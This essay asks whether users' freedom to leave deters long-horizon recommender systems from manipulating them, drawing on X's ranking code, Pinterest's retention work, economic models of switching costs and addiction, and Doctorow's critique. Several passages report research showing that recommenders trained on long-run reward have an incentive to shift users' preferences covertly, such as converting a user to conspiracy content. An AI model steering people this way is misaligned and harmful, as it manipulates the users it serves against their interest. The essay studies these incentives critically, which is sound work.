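# Does Users' Freedom to Leave Stop Platforms from Manipulating Them over the Long Run?

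## Long-horizon recommenders, manipulation and the ways users leave

A recommender is a program that chooses which items each user of an online service sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Recommenders fill the main feeds of YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, X and Pinterest. Most of these services are free because the firms behind them make their money by selling users' time to advertisers. Critics worry that recommenders will learn to manipulate people. A common reply is that users can leave a service that treats them badly, so a firm that looks far enough ahead has reason to treat them well. Whether this holds depends on what the recommender optimizes, over how long a period, and how easily users can leave.

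### From behavior to a training signal

X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its feed, so it is one of the few large recommenders whose code outsiders can partly read. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 release through four stages. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Machine-learning models then rank the posts by predicting how the user will engage with each one. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

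The ranking stage turns behavior into a number. In the version that X released in 2023, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed, a neural network estimates the probability of each kind of reaction to a post: a reply, a repost, a like, a profile click, a video view, negative feedback. A formula then multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

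S = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that one post has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, while a catchier post has 0.5%, 4% and 25%. The first scores 0.33 and the second about 0.23, so the first ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, the scores become 0.16 and 0.19, so the catchier post ranks higher, though nothing about the user or the posts has changed. Data can correct the probabilities because they are forecasts, but the weights are a judgment by the platform, as Li and Gao point out.

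The user's actual reactions become data for training the next version of the model. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people who pick one option over another show that they prefer it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains that this idea is unreliable because people are not fully rational and can choose only among the options in front of them. Recommenders also influence users in turn, since a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable.

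### Clickbait and the case for a longer horizon

The reactions in X's 2023 formula do not include whether the user opens the app the next week. A score of this kind measures immediate engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks and watch time. Clickbait, an item whose headline promises more than the item delivers, scores well because users click before they are disappointed.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model clickbait as a small decision problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Clickbait earns a higher reward at once, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and later rewards fall. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, but one with a longer planning horizon does not, because it counts the later losses. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

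Engineers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much a reward one period later counts today. If the period is a week, a visit a year from now has about 0.4% of the weight of a visit today when γ is 0.9, and about 59% when γ is 0.99. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of objective because it is a family of methods in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward summed over time. *PrefRec* (2022) proposed using it because it is very hard to connect a change in long-term engagement with any single recommendation, and a method that optimizes cumulative reward at least has the right objective.

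Pinterest, the image-sharing service, shows how far practice has come and where it still falls short. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write the ideal objective as the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ

where Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set window after the recommendation at time *t*, and 0 if not. This is an objective for retention, the probability that a user active in one period is active in the next. They then explain why they do not train on it directly. Return signals are sparse, they arrive late, and nobody can say with confidence which of many recommendations earned them.

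So the team looked for early behavior that predicts return. They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of two successive weeks and tried to predict which of them would be active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks, as about 4% were. Their model separated the two groups only moderately well (an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but well enough to show which signals were useful. Clicks were positively associated with return, but the association turned negative once the team adjusted for how much each user had seen. Saving images and following long chains of related ones stayed positive. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for these deeper actions and penalizes images that a user opens and quickly abandons. The team reports that engagement and retention measures both rose in live tests.

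A firm can also lengthen its horizon without any of these techniques. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that people repeatedly retrain and retune short-term systems, and that this outer loop may itself push towards whatever long-run strategy most increases profit. The term "long-horizon optimizer" therefore covers either a recommender or the firm that tunes it, if it maximizes reward summed over weeks to years.

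### The puzzle

When a recommender optimizes over a longer horizon, its objective includes whether users return, so harm that drives them away lowers its reward. It also has more time to change them. No recommender can addict anyone with one item, as Carroll and Chan's group remark, but one that optimizes over many steps might change a person gradually. In 2023 the group wrote that many platforms seemed to be considering a switch to long-term metrics, partly to reduce clickbait, and called it ironic that the switch would allow slower manipulation that is probably harder to detect.

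The 2024 paper gives a numerical example of the trade. Bob does not want conspiracy videos. If the system shows him one, he rates it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later conspiracy video at +100. The ratings cancel over two steps and have a positive sum from the third. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, will therefore always convert him if it plans over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings in which a single action permanently changes the user's preferences: if the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, a sufficiently long horizon makes the change optimal.

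However, the model gives Bob no option to close his account after that first bad video. If he closed it, there would be no later rewards. Most of the disagreement over long-horizon recommenders is about how often real users resemble him.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that long-horizon training gives systems a direct incentive to shift preferences so that users become easier to satisfy. This incentive does not prove that deployed systems act on it. In the paper's experiments with simulated users, recommenders that had to keep preference shifts within a range deemed safe could avoid manipulative behavior and still generate engagement. This approach required someone to decide which shifts were safe.

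### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation between people, let alone by software. The 2023 paper therefore maps the possible definitions along four features without choosing one.

A system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior raises the reward it receives in training. The system may still not adopt the behavior if it lacks the data or capacity to learn to do so.

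In the paper's sense, a system has intent only if we can understand it as planning how its behavior affects some objective, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. This criterion separates systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful item shown once while the system tries things at random. There is no settled way to measure intent.

On one account that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. For a recommender, "without it" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all, and whether the recommender counts as harmful can depend on which comparison is used.

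Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. The paper treats it as a likely prerequisite for manipulation. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they do not.

Here, manipulation means covertly steering a user's choices or preferences, against the user's interest, in ways that serve the platform's objective. A video series that keeps people watching because they have already spent hours on it would be a mild case if they would rather have stopped.

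Covertness matters most for exit, because people can hardly leave in protest at something they have not noticed. Users have little chance of inspecting a feed. Even at X, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the released code, and the components that filter and rank posts are among those that outsiders can inspect least. But users who dislike the result can leave without knowing its cause. The threat of exit therefore fails to restrain covert manipulation only if users also fail to notice the result, or if, like Bob, they change until they like it.

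### Three ways of leaving, and one way of complaining

Exit covers everything from putting the phone down ten minutes earlier to deleting an account, and the forms cost a platform different things.

When sessions get shorter, users see fewer items and, if ad load (the share of what they see that is advertising) stays the same, fewer ads. The platform's loss is small per visit, easy to reverse, and visible within minutes. Shorter sessions may also be an early warning that users will take longer to return. Wang and colleagues found that Pinterest users returned sooner after longer sessions, with a median difference in return time of about 2.2 hours between sessions above and below five minutes. This is a correlation, and keen users may simply stay longer and return sooner.

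When a user visits less often, the platform loses whole sessions and the behavioral data they would have produced. A user who stops visiting for a month also leaves friends with less to read and fewer replies. Retention then starts to dominate the user's long-run value to the platform. A user who returns each week with probability 0.98 stays for 50 weeks on average, and one who returns with probability 0.99 stays for 100. That increase of one percentage point doubles the expected stay whether it comes from a better feed or from making it harder to leave.

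When a user closes their account, the platform loses all of that user's future activity at once, and usually the ability to call them back with notifications. Account closure is also the hardest way of leaving for a recommender to learn from, because it happens at most once per account and may follow months of recommendations, any of which could have contributed. For a subscription service, by contrast, only cancellation cuts revenue, because a subscriber who watches less still pays the same.

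The economist Albert O. Hirschman gave the general theory of such responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a firm, organization or state that is getting worse can exit, by withdrawing, or use voice, by complaining and trying to get things repaired. The organization learns from exit only that something is wrong, whereas voice also gives the reasons. People often complain less when leaving is easier. Hirschman's example is a declining public school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have explained what had failed. Because its public funding gives it little financial reason to respond, it stays bad.

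Users of a feed can exercise voice by pressing a "not interested" button, filing a report, posting angrily or campaigning. Some of this feedback affects ranking, as in X's formula, which includes a prediction of negative feedback. Covert manipulation weakens voice more than exit, because users must identify a problem to complain about it but can leave without doing so.

### What stands between a user and the door

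Economists have names for the conditions that decide whether exit is a real option.

A switching cost is what a user loses by moving to a rival. Someone who changes music services after ten years has to rebuild their playlists and put up with suggestions that aren't based on those ten years of listening.

A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Even a well-designed messaging app is useless if no one else is on it.

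A user is locked in when they would prefer to leave but stay because of switching costs or network effects. For example, a father who dislikes a social network may keep his account because the other parents from his daughter's class arrange everything there.

Multi-homing means using several competing services at once, as many people do with Instagram and TikTok. They can leave one app just by opening the other, which also makes it easy to return.

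In an attention market, services are free to users, and firms compete for users' time, which they sell to advertisers. Commercial radio has worked this way for generations, with stations selling advertisers the minutes between songs.

People who agree on all these definitions still expect different things of a long-horizon recommender. Some think the freedom to leave restrains platforms, because manipulated users eventually leave, which makes manipulation unprofitable for a system that counts their future use. Others think platforms profit from dependence, meaning continued use that the user would on reflection rather cut down, because habit and lock-in make users who find it hard to leave worth more. Still others think competition for attention makes manipulation worse, since a firm that holds back may lose its users' time to a rival that does not.

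## The view that users' freedom to leave makes manipulation unprofitable

In 2021, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, argued on the company's behalf that its interest in keeping users for decades restrains what it shows them.

The journalist Casey Newton asked Nick Clegg whether Facebook had an incentive to show people polarizing posts. Clegg replied, in Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, that such posts are a "sugar rush" that might hold people a little longer today. He said a company that wants people to be using its products decades from now has no reason to serve them, and that Facebook wanted to "solve for 10 or 20 years, not for 10 or 20 extra minutes". OpenAI has since said similarly that, with ChatGPT, it cares more about whether users come back than about how long they stay. Clegg's reasoning also applies to anything else that holds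 people now and puts them off later.

In *You and the Algorithm*, an essay that Facebook put on its site at the same time, Clegg objected to critics who portray users as powerless victims of manipulative algorithms. His main evidence, in the longer text that SmartCompany reprinted, is that Facebook changed its feed in 2018 to favor posts from friends and family over posts from the pages of media companies, politicians and celebrities. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that people would spend less time on the site as a result. According to Clegg, they spent 50 million fewer hours a day there, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. If he is right, Facebook was willing to accept less use of its site. Its motive is less clear, because rivals can't copy a feed full of a user's friends, so the change could have made users more content or just less likely to leave.

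Clegg added that advertisers don't want their brands next to extreme content. The Border Mail's *Facebook defends algorithm driven reality* reported that more than 1,000 companies had stopped paying for ads on Facebook during a boycott the year before. Advertisers can leave as users can, but their leaving restrains only content that embarrasses a brand. It doesn't discourage a feed from keeping someone up until three in the morning with cooking videos.

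### Cheating a customer who might come back

Economists made this argument about ordinary goods long before social media existed. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), asked why a firm would deliver the quality it promises when buyers can't check it before they pay and no court will enforce the promise. They answered that cheating saves the firm money once but loses it the profit on future sales, so the firm stays honest as long as the present value of that profit exceeds the saving. This works only if the price is above cost, because a firm that breaks even on each sale loses nothing when its customers leave.

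In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Carl Shapiro explained the extra profit as the return on an investment that a new firm makes when it sells good products at the low price buyers will pay an unknown seller. In his model, the premium the firm later charges equals the extra cost of making the good product, multiplied by the interest rate over the time buyers take to learn what they got. The longer they take, the larger the premium has to be to keep the firm from lowering its quality.

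The theory fits a free feed better than a shop in one respect. Serving one more user costs a platform very little, so nearly all the advertising revenue from a future visit is profit that the platform loses if the user leaves. But Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers talk to each other, so that a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. This assumption fits a personalized feed less well, because every user sees something different and can learn little about their own feed from another person's bad experience.

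Henry Farrell, a political scientist, has a more basic objection. Equitable Growth's *Must-read* quotes his reply to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who had argued that Facebook spends billions of dollars making its algorithm more attuned to what users want. Farrell answered that the algorithm is supposed to suit Facebook, which makes its money by selling its users to advertisers. He granted that this gives Facebook some incentive to make the site attractive, so that people come, and sticky, so that they keep using it. The repeat-purchase argument holds regardless of who pays, since losing a user still costs the firm money. But it matters a good deal whether people keep coming because the site is attractive or because it is sticky, and the revenue looks the same either way.

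### What a lost user costs

A short calculation gives the size of the deterrent. Suppose an honest policy earns 1 a week from each active user, and that a user active this week is active next week with probability *r*. The firm discounts each later week by γ. The user is then worth

1 + γr + (γr)² + … = 1 / (1 − γr)

Now suppose that manipulation raises the weekly revenue to 1 + *g* but lowers retention to *r′*. The user is worth (1 + *g*) / (1 − γr′). Manipulation loses money when this is the smaller number, which happens when

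g < γ(r − r′) / (1 − γr)

The right-hand side is a threshold: the extra weekly revenue that manipulation must bring in to pay for the users it drives away.

With *r* = 0.99, *r′* = 0.98 and γ = 0.999, which discounts revenue by about 5 percent a year, manipulation is profitable only if it raises weekly revenue by more than about 91 percent. A 20 percent rise would be large for most product teams, but it would leave a manipulated user worth 57, compared with 91 for an honestly treated one. With γ = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 1 percent, and the same 20 percent rise increases a user's value from about 2.0 to 2.4, even though users behave as before.

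When γ is close to 1, the threshold is roughly the proportional rise in the rate at which users leave. If manipulation lowers retention from 99 to 98 percent, that rate doubles, so manipulation must nearly double revenue to be profitable. If it lowers a less popular service's retention from 90 to 89 percent, it needs to raise revenue by only about 10 percent. Users' freedom to leave therefore restrains a platform most when its users are already loyal, and defenders of the largest platforms can cite this. They can add that one departure often causes others, a loss that the formula leaves out.

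The relevant γ is the one in the recommender's training objective and in the decisions of the people who tune it. A firm that values long-term profit can easily run a recommender that optimizes for the short term. Few people outside the companies know how large *r* − *r′* is for any real change to a feed, although Google has measured something close to it for its search ads.

### Satisfaction as a running total

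In the calculation above, one switch to manipulation changes retention permanently, but real users put up with some bad days. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which goodwill accumulates and the app can use it up.

Each time the user opens the app, it shows one item. The item earns some revenue and gives the user a good or bad experience, and the most lucrative items may be the most annoying. The user's satisfaction, *x*, is the sum of all the experiences so far. A user who is active now stays active in the next period with probability *f*(*x*), which never falls as satisfaction rises. A user who has left comes back in any period with a lower probability, (1 − *c*)*f*(*x*), where *c* lies between 0 and 1. While the user is away, the app earns nothing and cannot improve the user's opinion of it.

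Planning for such a user looks hard, because the app has to think about revenue, mood and absence together. Calvano and colleagues prove that it can treat the user as captive and put all of the absences into the discount rate. If a user stays away for three periods, the next revenue arrives after four periods and not one, so the app discounts it by γ⁴ and not by γ. Averaged over all the possible absences, the discount factor between one visit and the next is γ multiplied by

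f̃ = f + (1 − f) · γ(1 − c)f / [1 − γ(1 − (1 − c)f)]

The first term is the chance that the user stays. The second is the chance that the user leaves, times the value of an eventual return, discounted for the wait. An app with dissatisfied users is therefore run as if its owners were impatient, however far ahead they plan.

How much the app invests in its users depends on what Calvano and colleagues call modified demand elasticity, the proportional change in f̃ when satisfaction rises a little. Ordinary demand elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to a price, while the modified version measures how strongly the app's future revenue responds to how it treats the user. It accounts for the user's habits, the difficulty of returning and the app's patience.

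They then prove the closest thing this view has to a theorem. If a user's expected lifetime revenue is large enough, a profit-maximizing app will not let satisfaction stay below a given level for more than a small share of visits. The revenue required is smaller when the elasticity is higher, so an app whose users react sharply to bad treatment has to treat even moderately valuable users well. The proof leaves some constants unspecified, so nobody can calculate whether a real app's revenue is large enough, and the condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

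In the model, however, the freedom to leave protects only users with moderate satisfaction, whose next visit is in doubt. Once satisfaction is so high that *f* has almost stopped rising, a few bad items barely hurt the app, so its best move is to show whatever earns the most. The same is true for users who are already so dissatisfied that they hardly ever come.

### When coming back is hard

The 91 percent threshold assumed that a user who leaves never returns. In the model of Calvano and colleagues this is the extreme case *c* = 1, and a user held at a steady level of satisfaction is then worth 1/(1 − γp), where *p* is the chance of staying, just as in the simpler formula. At the other extreme, *c* = 0, a user who skipped last week is as likely to show up this week as one who didn't. Manipulation that cuts the weekly chance of a visit from 0.99 to 0.98 then loses the app about one visit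 in a hundred, and the threshold falls to about 1 percent, even with γ at 0.999. A patient app loses little when users leave and later return, so on this account the long horizon in Clegg's argument does little to deter manipulation unless departures last.

Calvano and colleagues call *c* "friction" and show that raising it can make an app treat its users better. In their example, γ is 0.9 and satisfaction has three levels. Users who dislike the app stop using it, lukewarm users continue with probability 60 percent, and enthusiasts continue with probability 99 percent. An ordinary item earns the app 1. The app can give up some revenue once to turn a lukewarm user into an enthusiast, or earn the same amount extra once and lose the user. When that amount is 4, the app's expected revenue is as follows.

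| What the app does | Users return easily (*c* = 0) | Users never return (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the user lukewarm | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Gives up 4 to win the user over | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Takes 4 extra and loses the user | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When users return easily, the app does best to leave them lukewarm, with a 60 percent chance of staying each period. When users who leave never return, those odds would soon lose them for good, so the app pays to win them over. It earns less than it does when users return easily, but the user is happier and uses the app more over the first hundred periods, about 63 times compared with 60 for the lukewarm user.

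The margin in the right-hand column is thin. With the amount at 4.5, winning the user over yields about 4.7 and cashing in yields 5.5, so an app whose users never return would cash in and lose them. If users return easily, it still keeps them lukewarm, because that yields the most, at 6.4. Friction can therefore lead an app to treat users well or to exploit them, depending on how much there is to take. Calvano and colleagues find that the favorable effect appears when users are already likely to stay, since the app then has a valuable relationship to protect.

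"Friction" here means difficulty in coming back, not difficulty in leaving. An app that can send notifications has low friction because it can call people back. Switching costs, which make it hard to leave, would enter the model through *f*, as a high chance of staying even when satisfaction is low. They would flatten *f* and lower the elasticity, which would weaken the app's reason to invest. The result does not suggest that platforms treat locked-in users better.

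Calvano and colleagues also use Instagram as a hypothetical to ask what happens when a rival becomes more addictive. A user with moderate interest opens it on 60 percent of days, and one they label addicted opens it on 90 percent. Getting the user addicted costs Instagram 6 in revenue, again as a one-time loss, and at first this isn't worthwhile because moderate use yields 12.4 and addiction 12.1. Then competitors switch to more addictive content, which makes a user who skips Instagram one day half as likely to open it the next. Moderate use now yields 9.4 and addiction 10.7, so Instagram's best policy is to make the user addicted too. The user ends up opening it on more than 80 percent of days.

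The arithmetic is the same as in the more benign example, where the user at the top level was an enthusiast. Calvano and colleagues describe Instagram's response both as becoming more addictive and as showing fewer ads to keep users. The model tracks how likely people are to come back, but it has no separate variable for whether coming back is good for them.

### Creators who chase the metric

A platform can drive its users to the edge of leaving without planning to. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who each choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait headlines or provocation. Both raise engagement, and tricks take less effort, but users like quality and dislike tricks. The platform recommends to each user the item with the highest engagement score among those the user would accept. Users refuse anything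 worse than their outside option, which has a value of 0, so the model includes a form of exit.

Suppose an item made with no effort is worth 1 to the user, a unit of quality adds 1, a unit of tricks subtracts 1, and tricks take the creator no effort. If the platform ranks by engagement, a creator who stops adding tricks while the user still gets something out of the item will lose the recommendation to a rival who adds more. Creators therefore keep adding tricks until the item is worth exactly 0 to the user. If the platform instead recommended acceptable items at random, creators would gain nothing from tricks or from effort, and the user would get 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove more generally that when users have identical tastes and get some value from an effortless item, ranking by engagement leaves them strictly worse off than random recommendation. When users differ in their tolerance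 for tricks, either method can be better for them.

Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality alone. This happens when users differ enough that each creator aims at a narrow group and invests little in quality. It doesn't happen when users are identical. The comparison is somewhat idealized, because a platform can't observe quality directly and would have to estimate it, for instance from surveys.

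Immorlica and colleagues conclude that engagement ranking may fail to keep users in the long run, especially where several platforms compete. This is an inference, since users in their model decide about one item at a time and never choose whether to come back. But it is a natural one, and it supports the view that users' freedom to leave discourages manipulation. If a platform gives users no more than their next best option does, it will lose them to anyone who offers slightly more, so a firm with a long horizon has reason to change the metric. The model also shows that the right to refuse, by itself, guarantees users only as much as their alternatives are worth, which is little if every alternative is equally manipulative.

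### What has to be true of users

The argument holds only if users notice reasonably soon that the service has become worse for them. In the baseline example, retention drops in the first week. If it instead stays at 0.99 for a year of manipulation and then falls to 0.98, the threshold drops from 91 percent to about 37 percent. If users take two years to notice, the threshold is about 18 percent, and the manipulation that raised revenue by a fifth becomes profitable. This is another form of Shapiro's point about slow learners, and people are especially slow to notice gradual changes in their own tastes.

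Noticing manipulation does little for people who can't act on it. Clegg's essay treats users as free agents who shape their own feeds, but Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* disputes the premise that people have the agency to make informed decisions about what they use. Whatever their agency, the calculation depends only on how many users leave. People who are locked in will put up with a lot of bad treatment before closing their accounts. If only a tenth as many users left in response to manipulation, so that retention fell from 0.99 to 0.989, the threshold would be about 9 percent.

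Finally, the manipulation itself has to make users leave. People also quit apps because they change jobs or get bored, and those departures don't discourage manipulation because they would have happened anyway. The argument depends on the gap between *r* and *r′*, and it assumes that *r′* is smaller. But some manipulation may increase retention by building a habit. If it raised weekly retention from 0.99 to 0.995, it would pay even if it cut weekly revenue by 45 percent.

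## The view that platforms profit from users who find it hard to leave

According to the argument from exit, retention is a sign that users are content. Critics reply that a firm can also retain users by making it hard to leave, and that training a system on long-run use rewards whichever method is easier.

### Dependence in the weekly example

In the earlier calculation, an honestly treated user was worth 91, and manipulation lost money because it drove people away. If manipulation instead builds a habit that raises weekly retention from 0.99 to 0.995, the average stay rises from 100 weeks to 200. If it also raises weekly revenue by 20 percent, the user is worth 1.2 / (1 − 0.999 × 0.995), or about 200.

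In that case the firm gains both ways, so even a short-sighted firm would do it. A more revealing case is a policy that gives up 20 percent of weekly revenue for as long as the user stays, for example by holding back ads at the moments when people tend to put the phone down. The user is still worth about 133 under this policy.

| Policy | Weekly revenue | Weekly retention | Value at γ = 0.999 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
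|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.99 | 91 | 2.0 |
| Builds dependence and earns more | 1.2 | 0.995 | 200 | 2.4 |
| Builds dependence and earns less | 0.8 | 0.995 | 133 | 1.6 |

The impatient optimizer in the right-hand column would never choose the last policy. That policy starts to beat honesty when γ reaches about 0.985, where revenue a year away counts for about 46 percent as much as revenue today. The long horizon that Clegg offered as a reassurance therefore makes this investment worthwhile.

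The result depends on the invented retention figure of 0.995. Raising weekly retention from 0.99 to 0.995 halves the number of users who leave in a given week, which is far more than most product teams could expect to achieve. The investment would still be profitable if retention rose only to a little over 0.992, which requires about 22 percent fewer departures. Economists have described several ways a firm might achieve this.

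### Habit

Becker and Murphy (1988) argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that people become strongly addicted to something only if their past use has a big effect on their current use. This feedback makes some levels of use unstable, so going slightly above one can lead to heavy use and going slightly below it can lead to stopping altogether. A man who watches short videos for twenty minutes a night might happily go on that way, but if a week in bed with flu takes him to an hour, each hour makes the next evening's more appealing.

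Each sale of such a good also increases later demand, so a patient seller will accept a loss to get a customer past the unstable point, while an impatient one won't. The last row of the table follows the same logic.

Becker and Murphy call the addiction rational because their consumer follows a consistent plan over time. In their theory, the man with the videos would have foreseen the habit and thought it worth having. The theory can therefore explain why habits are profitable without implying that anyone is worse off. Critics of the platforms need the further premise that many users are naive and underestimate how much a service will change their later behavior.

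The theory also implies a risk for the firm, because it predicts that people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey" and respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones. If feeds work the same way, a two-week test of a heavier ad load will lose the firm fewer users than a permanent increase would. Its most dependent users may also quit suddenly and completely, which a constant retention rate of 0.995 does not capture.

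### Switching costs

The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer write in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) that switching costs arise when a customer who changes sellers has to repeat an investment, such as buying equipment, learning how a product works or forming a relationship.

Farrell and Klemperer's basic model has two firms, one customer and two periods. If supplying the customer costs either firm 10 per period and switching suppliers costs the customer 4, the current supplier can charge just under 14 in the second period, because the other firm can't go below 10 without losing money. Both firms expect this, so in the first period they bid the price down to 6 to win the customer. They call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs" and give the example of banks that offer gifts to people who open an account. They add that a firm can exploit locked-in customers through low quality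 as easily as through high prices, and low quality is the form that matters for a service with no price.

The same pattern can occur in the weekly example. Suppose the platform gives up 20 percent of its revenue for the first year, while retention is still 0.99. After that, it earns 20 percent more than under the honest policy, from users who now stay with probability 0.995. A new user is then worth about 144, compared with 91 under the honest policy.

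Switching costs can be large even when nothing obvious stops people from switching. Farrell and Klemperer cite one estimate in which households that changed their brand of breakfast cereal behaved as if the change cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any of the brands. In another, 72 percent of television viewers acted as if switching channels had a cost. Researchers infer these costs from behavior, and inertia is easy to confuse with taste. But television viewers, like users of a feed, spend time rather than money, and they can change channels by pressing a button.

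Firms can also create switching costs on purpose, as airlines do with frequent-flyer programs. Day and Stemler (2020) describe a non-monetary version in the messaging app Snapchat. Two friends who send each other images every day build up a "streak", a count of consecutive days that ends for both if either misses a day. The longer the streak, the more they lose by taking a day off. Each friend also has a reason to bring the other back.

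### Other people and personal data

On a platform with network effects, other people's choices keep a user in place. Farrell and Klemperer describe how early users' choices constrain later ones and create what they call collective switching costs. Members of a neighborhood group might all prefer a different service, but anyone who moved alone would have nobody to talk to. If users could coordinate easily, firms would face strong pressure to offer them good terms. But people tend to join the network they expect others to join, and those expectations often follow past market share, so an established firm has little reason to offer a better deal.

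In the weekly calculation, network effects narrow the gap between *r* and *r′*, whereas habit can reverse it. Both can affect the same person, such as a teenager who feels compelled to check an app that their whole class uses.

Personal data also fits Farrell and Klemperer's account of switching costs, because a new service has to learn a user's tastes again. How much this matters depends on how fast the new service learns. If it takes only an evening, the switching cost won't keep anyone from leaving for long. The cost also disappears for people who already use both services, since Farrell and Klemperer point out that someone who has incurred a learning cost with two sellers can move between them freely.

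Data is harder to judge than a streak because it improves the feed and also makes the platform harder to leave. A platform that uses people's history to recommend things they are glad to have seen retains them by pleasing them. It can also use the same history to find the videos that will keep them up late.

### Addictive platforms and antitrust law

In *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement* (2022), Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein apply the economics of habit to social media. They argue that platforms use unpredictable rewards and content filtering to maximize "the disutility of nonuse", or craving. A platform can therefore keep users by making time away from its feed feel worse, as well as by improving the feed.

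Rosenquist and colleagues compare platforms with tobacco companies, which sold more cigarettes by raising the nicotine content, and with credit card issuers. Credit cards are useful in moderation, but an issuer profits from customers who underestimate how much they will borrow, so it gains by making the cost of debt hard to see. Rosenquist and colleagues think social media is also beneficial up to a point. After that, each extra minute is worth less to the user and eventually does harm, while the platform is unlikely to run out of profitable ads.

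Economists expect a monopolist to raise its price and sell less, so a cigarette monopoly could even be good for public health. Rosenquist and colleagues argue that the opposite can happen with an ad-funded platform, which has no price to raise for its users. If it faces little competition, it gains by making the service more addictive and showing more ads, so use can rise while users become worse off. Rosenquist and colleagues conclude that courts shouldn't accept extra minutes of use as evidence that a merger has benefited anyone. They also expect addiction to strengthen network effects, because addicted users are less willing to give up the rewards of the service they already use.

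Their medical evidence is weaker than the comparison with nicotine suggests. They acknowledge that heavy use doesn't qualify as addiction at the molecular level and that some of the studies they cite can't cleanly separate cause from correlation. But the economic argument requires only that use today increases use later, and that people would rather cut down on some of that later use.

### Doctorow's account of decline

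The writer Cory Doctorow gave this view its best-known name, "enshittification". In an interview with The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, he said that a platform is good to its users at first, finds ways to lock them in, and then makes the service worse for them to extract more value, which it uses to attract business customers. Later it extracts more value from the business customers too. Pixel Envy's *Enshittification* quotes a passage describing the last stage, when the remaining value goes to shareholders.

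Doctorow's main example, in *Social Quitting* (2023), is Facebook, which once had to win people over from MySpace, where their friends were. It offered them a tool that logged in to their MySpace accounts, copied their waiting messages into Facebook and posted their replies back, so they could move without losing touch with anyone. A few years later, when Facebook was large, it sued others who tried to do the same thing to it, and won, as Techdirt's *How The Enshittification Of Social Media Is Decreasing The Switching Costs* recounts. This is good evidence that switching costs are partly a business decision. It also fits Farrell and Klemperer's conclusion that large firms often prefer their products to be incompatible with those of rivals.

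On his blog, Pluralistic, Doctorow describes a parent who can't sign a child up for a baseball team without a Facebook account. The parent hates what the service has become but stays, because users are "holding each other hostage". In *Enshittification isn't caused by venture capital*, Doctorow (2025) grants that investors want profit at any cost, but he thinks making a service worse is profitable because users can't easily leave.

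Doctorow's baseball parent is locked in but knows that the service has become worse, so this is not manipulation in the covert sense. Rosenquist and colleagues are more concerned with people who are dependent and don't realize what is happening to them.

His account is also a history of a few firms, told with hindsight, and it doesn't estimate how many users stay only because they are stuck. The stages he describes bear differently on the long-horizon question. A patient firm spends money to attract and hold users. Squeezing them afterwards appeals more to an impatient firm, because the balance between exploiting existing customers and attracting new ones depends partly on interest rates, as Farrell and Klemperer note. A firm that values the distant future might make leaving very hard and still treat its users fairly well, because some could leave anyway.

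In the passage that Pixel Envy quotes, Doctorow concedes that the strategy works only "in measured amounts", because even the most locked-in user eventually walks away. Techdirt adds that the decline makes it easier to leave. If half of the baseball parents have already given up on Facebook, the league will start sending emails.

### The bargain at the start

Defenders of platforms can answer that firms compete for users before those users are locked in. In Farrell and Klemperer's basic model, the customer pays 6 and then 14, for a total of 20, the same as without switching costs. This holds even if the customer doesn't foresee the higher price, because firms do and bid the first price down. Michigan Public's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) reports that Doctorow regards the early deals at Amazon and Uber as predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to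 put its rivals out of business. Farrell and Klemperer attribute the below-cost prices in their model to ordinary competition for customers who will be profitable later, not predation.

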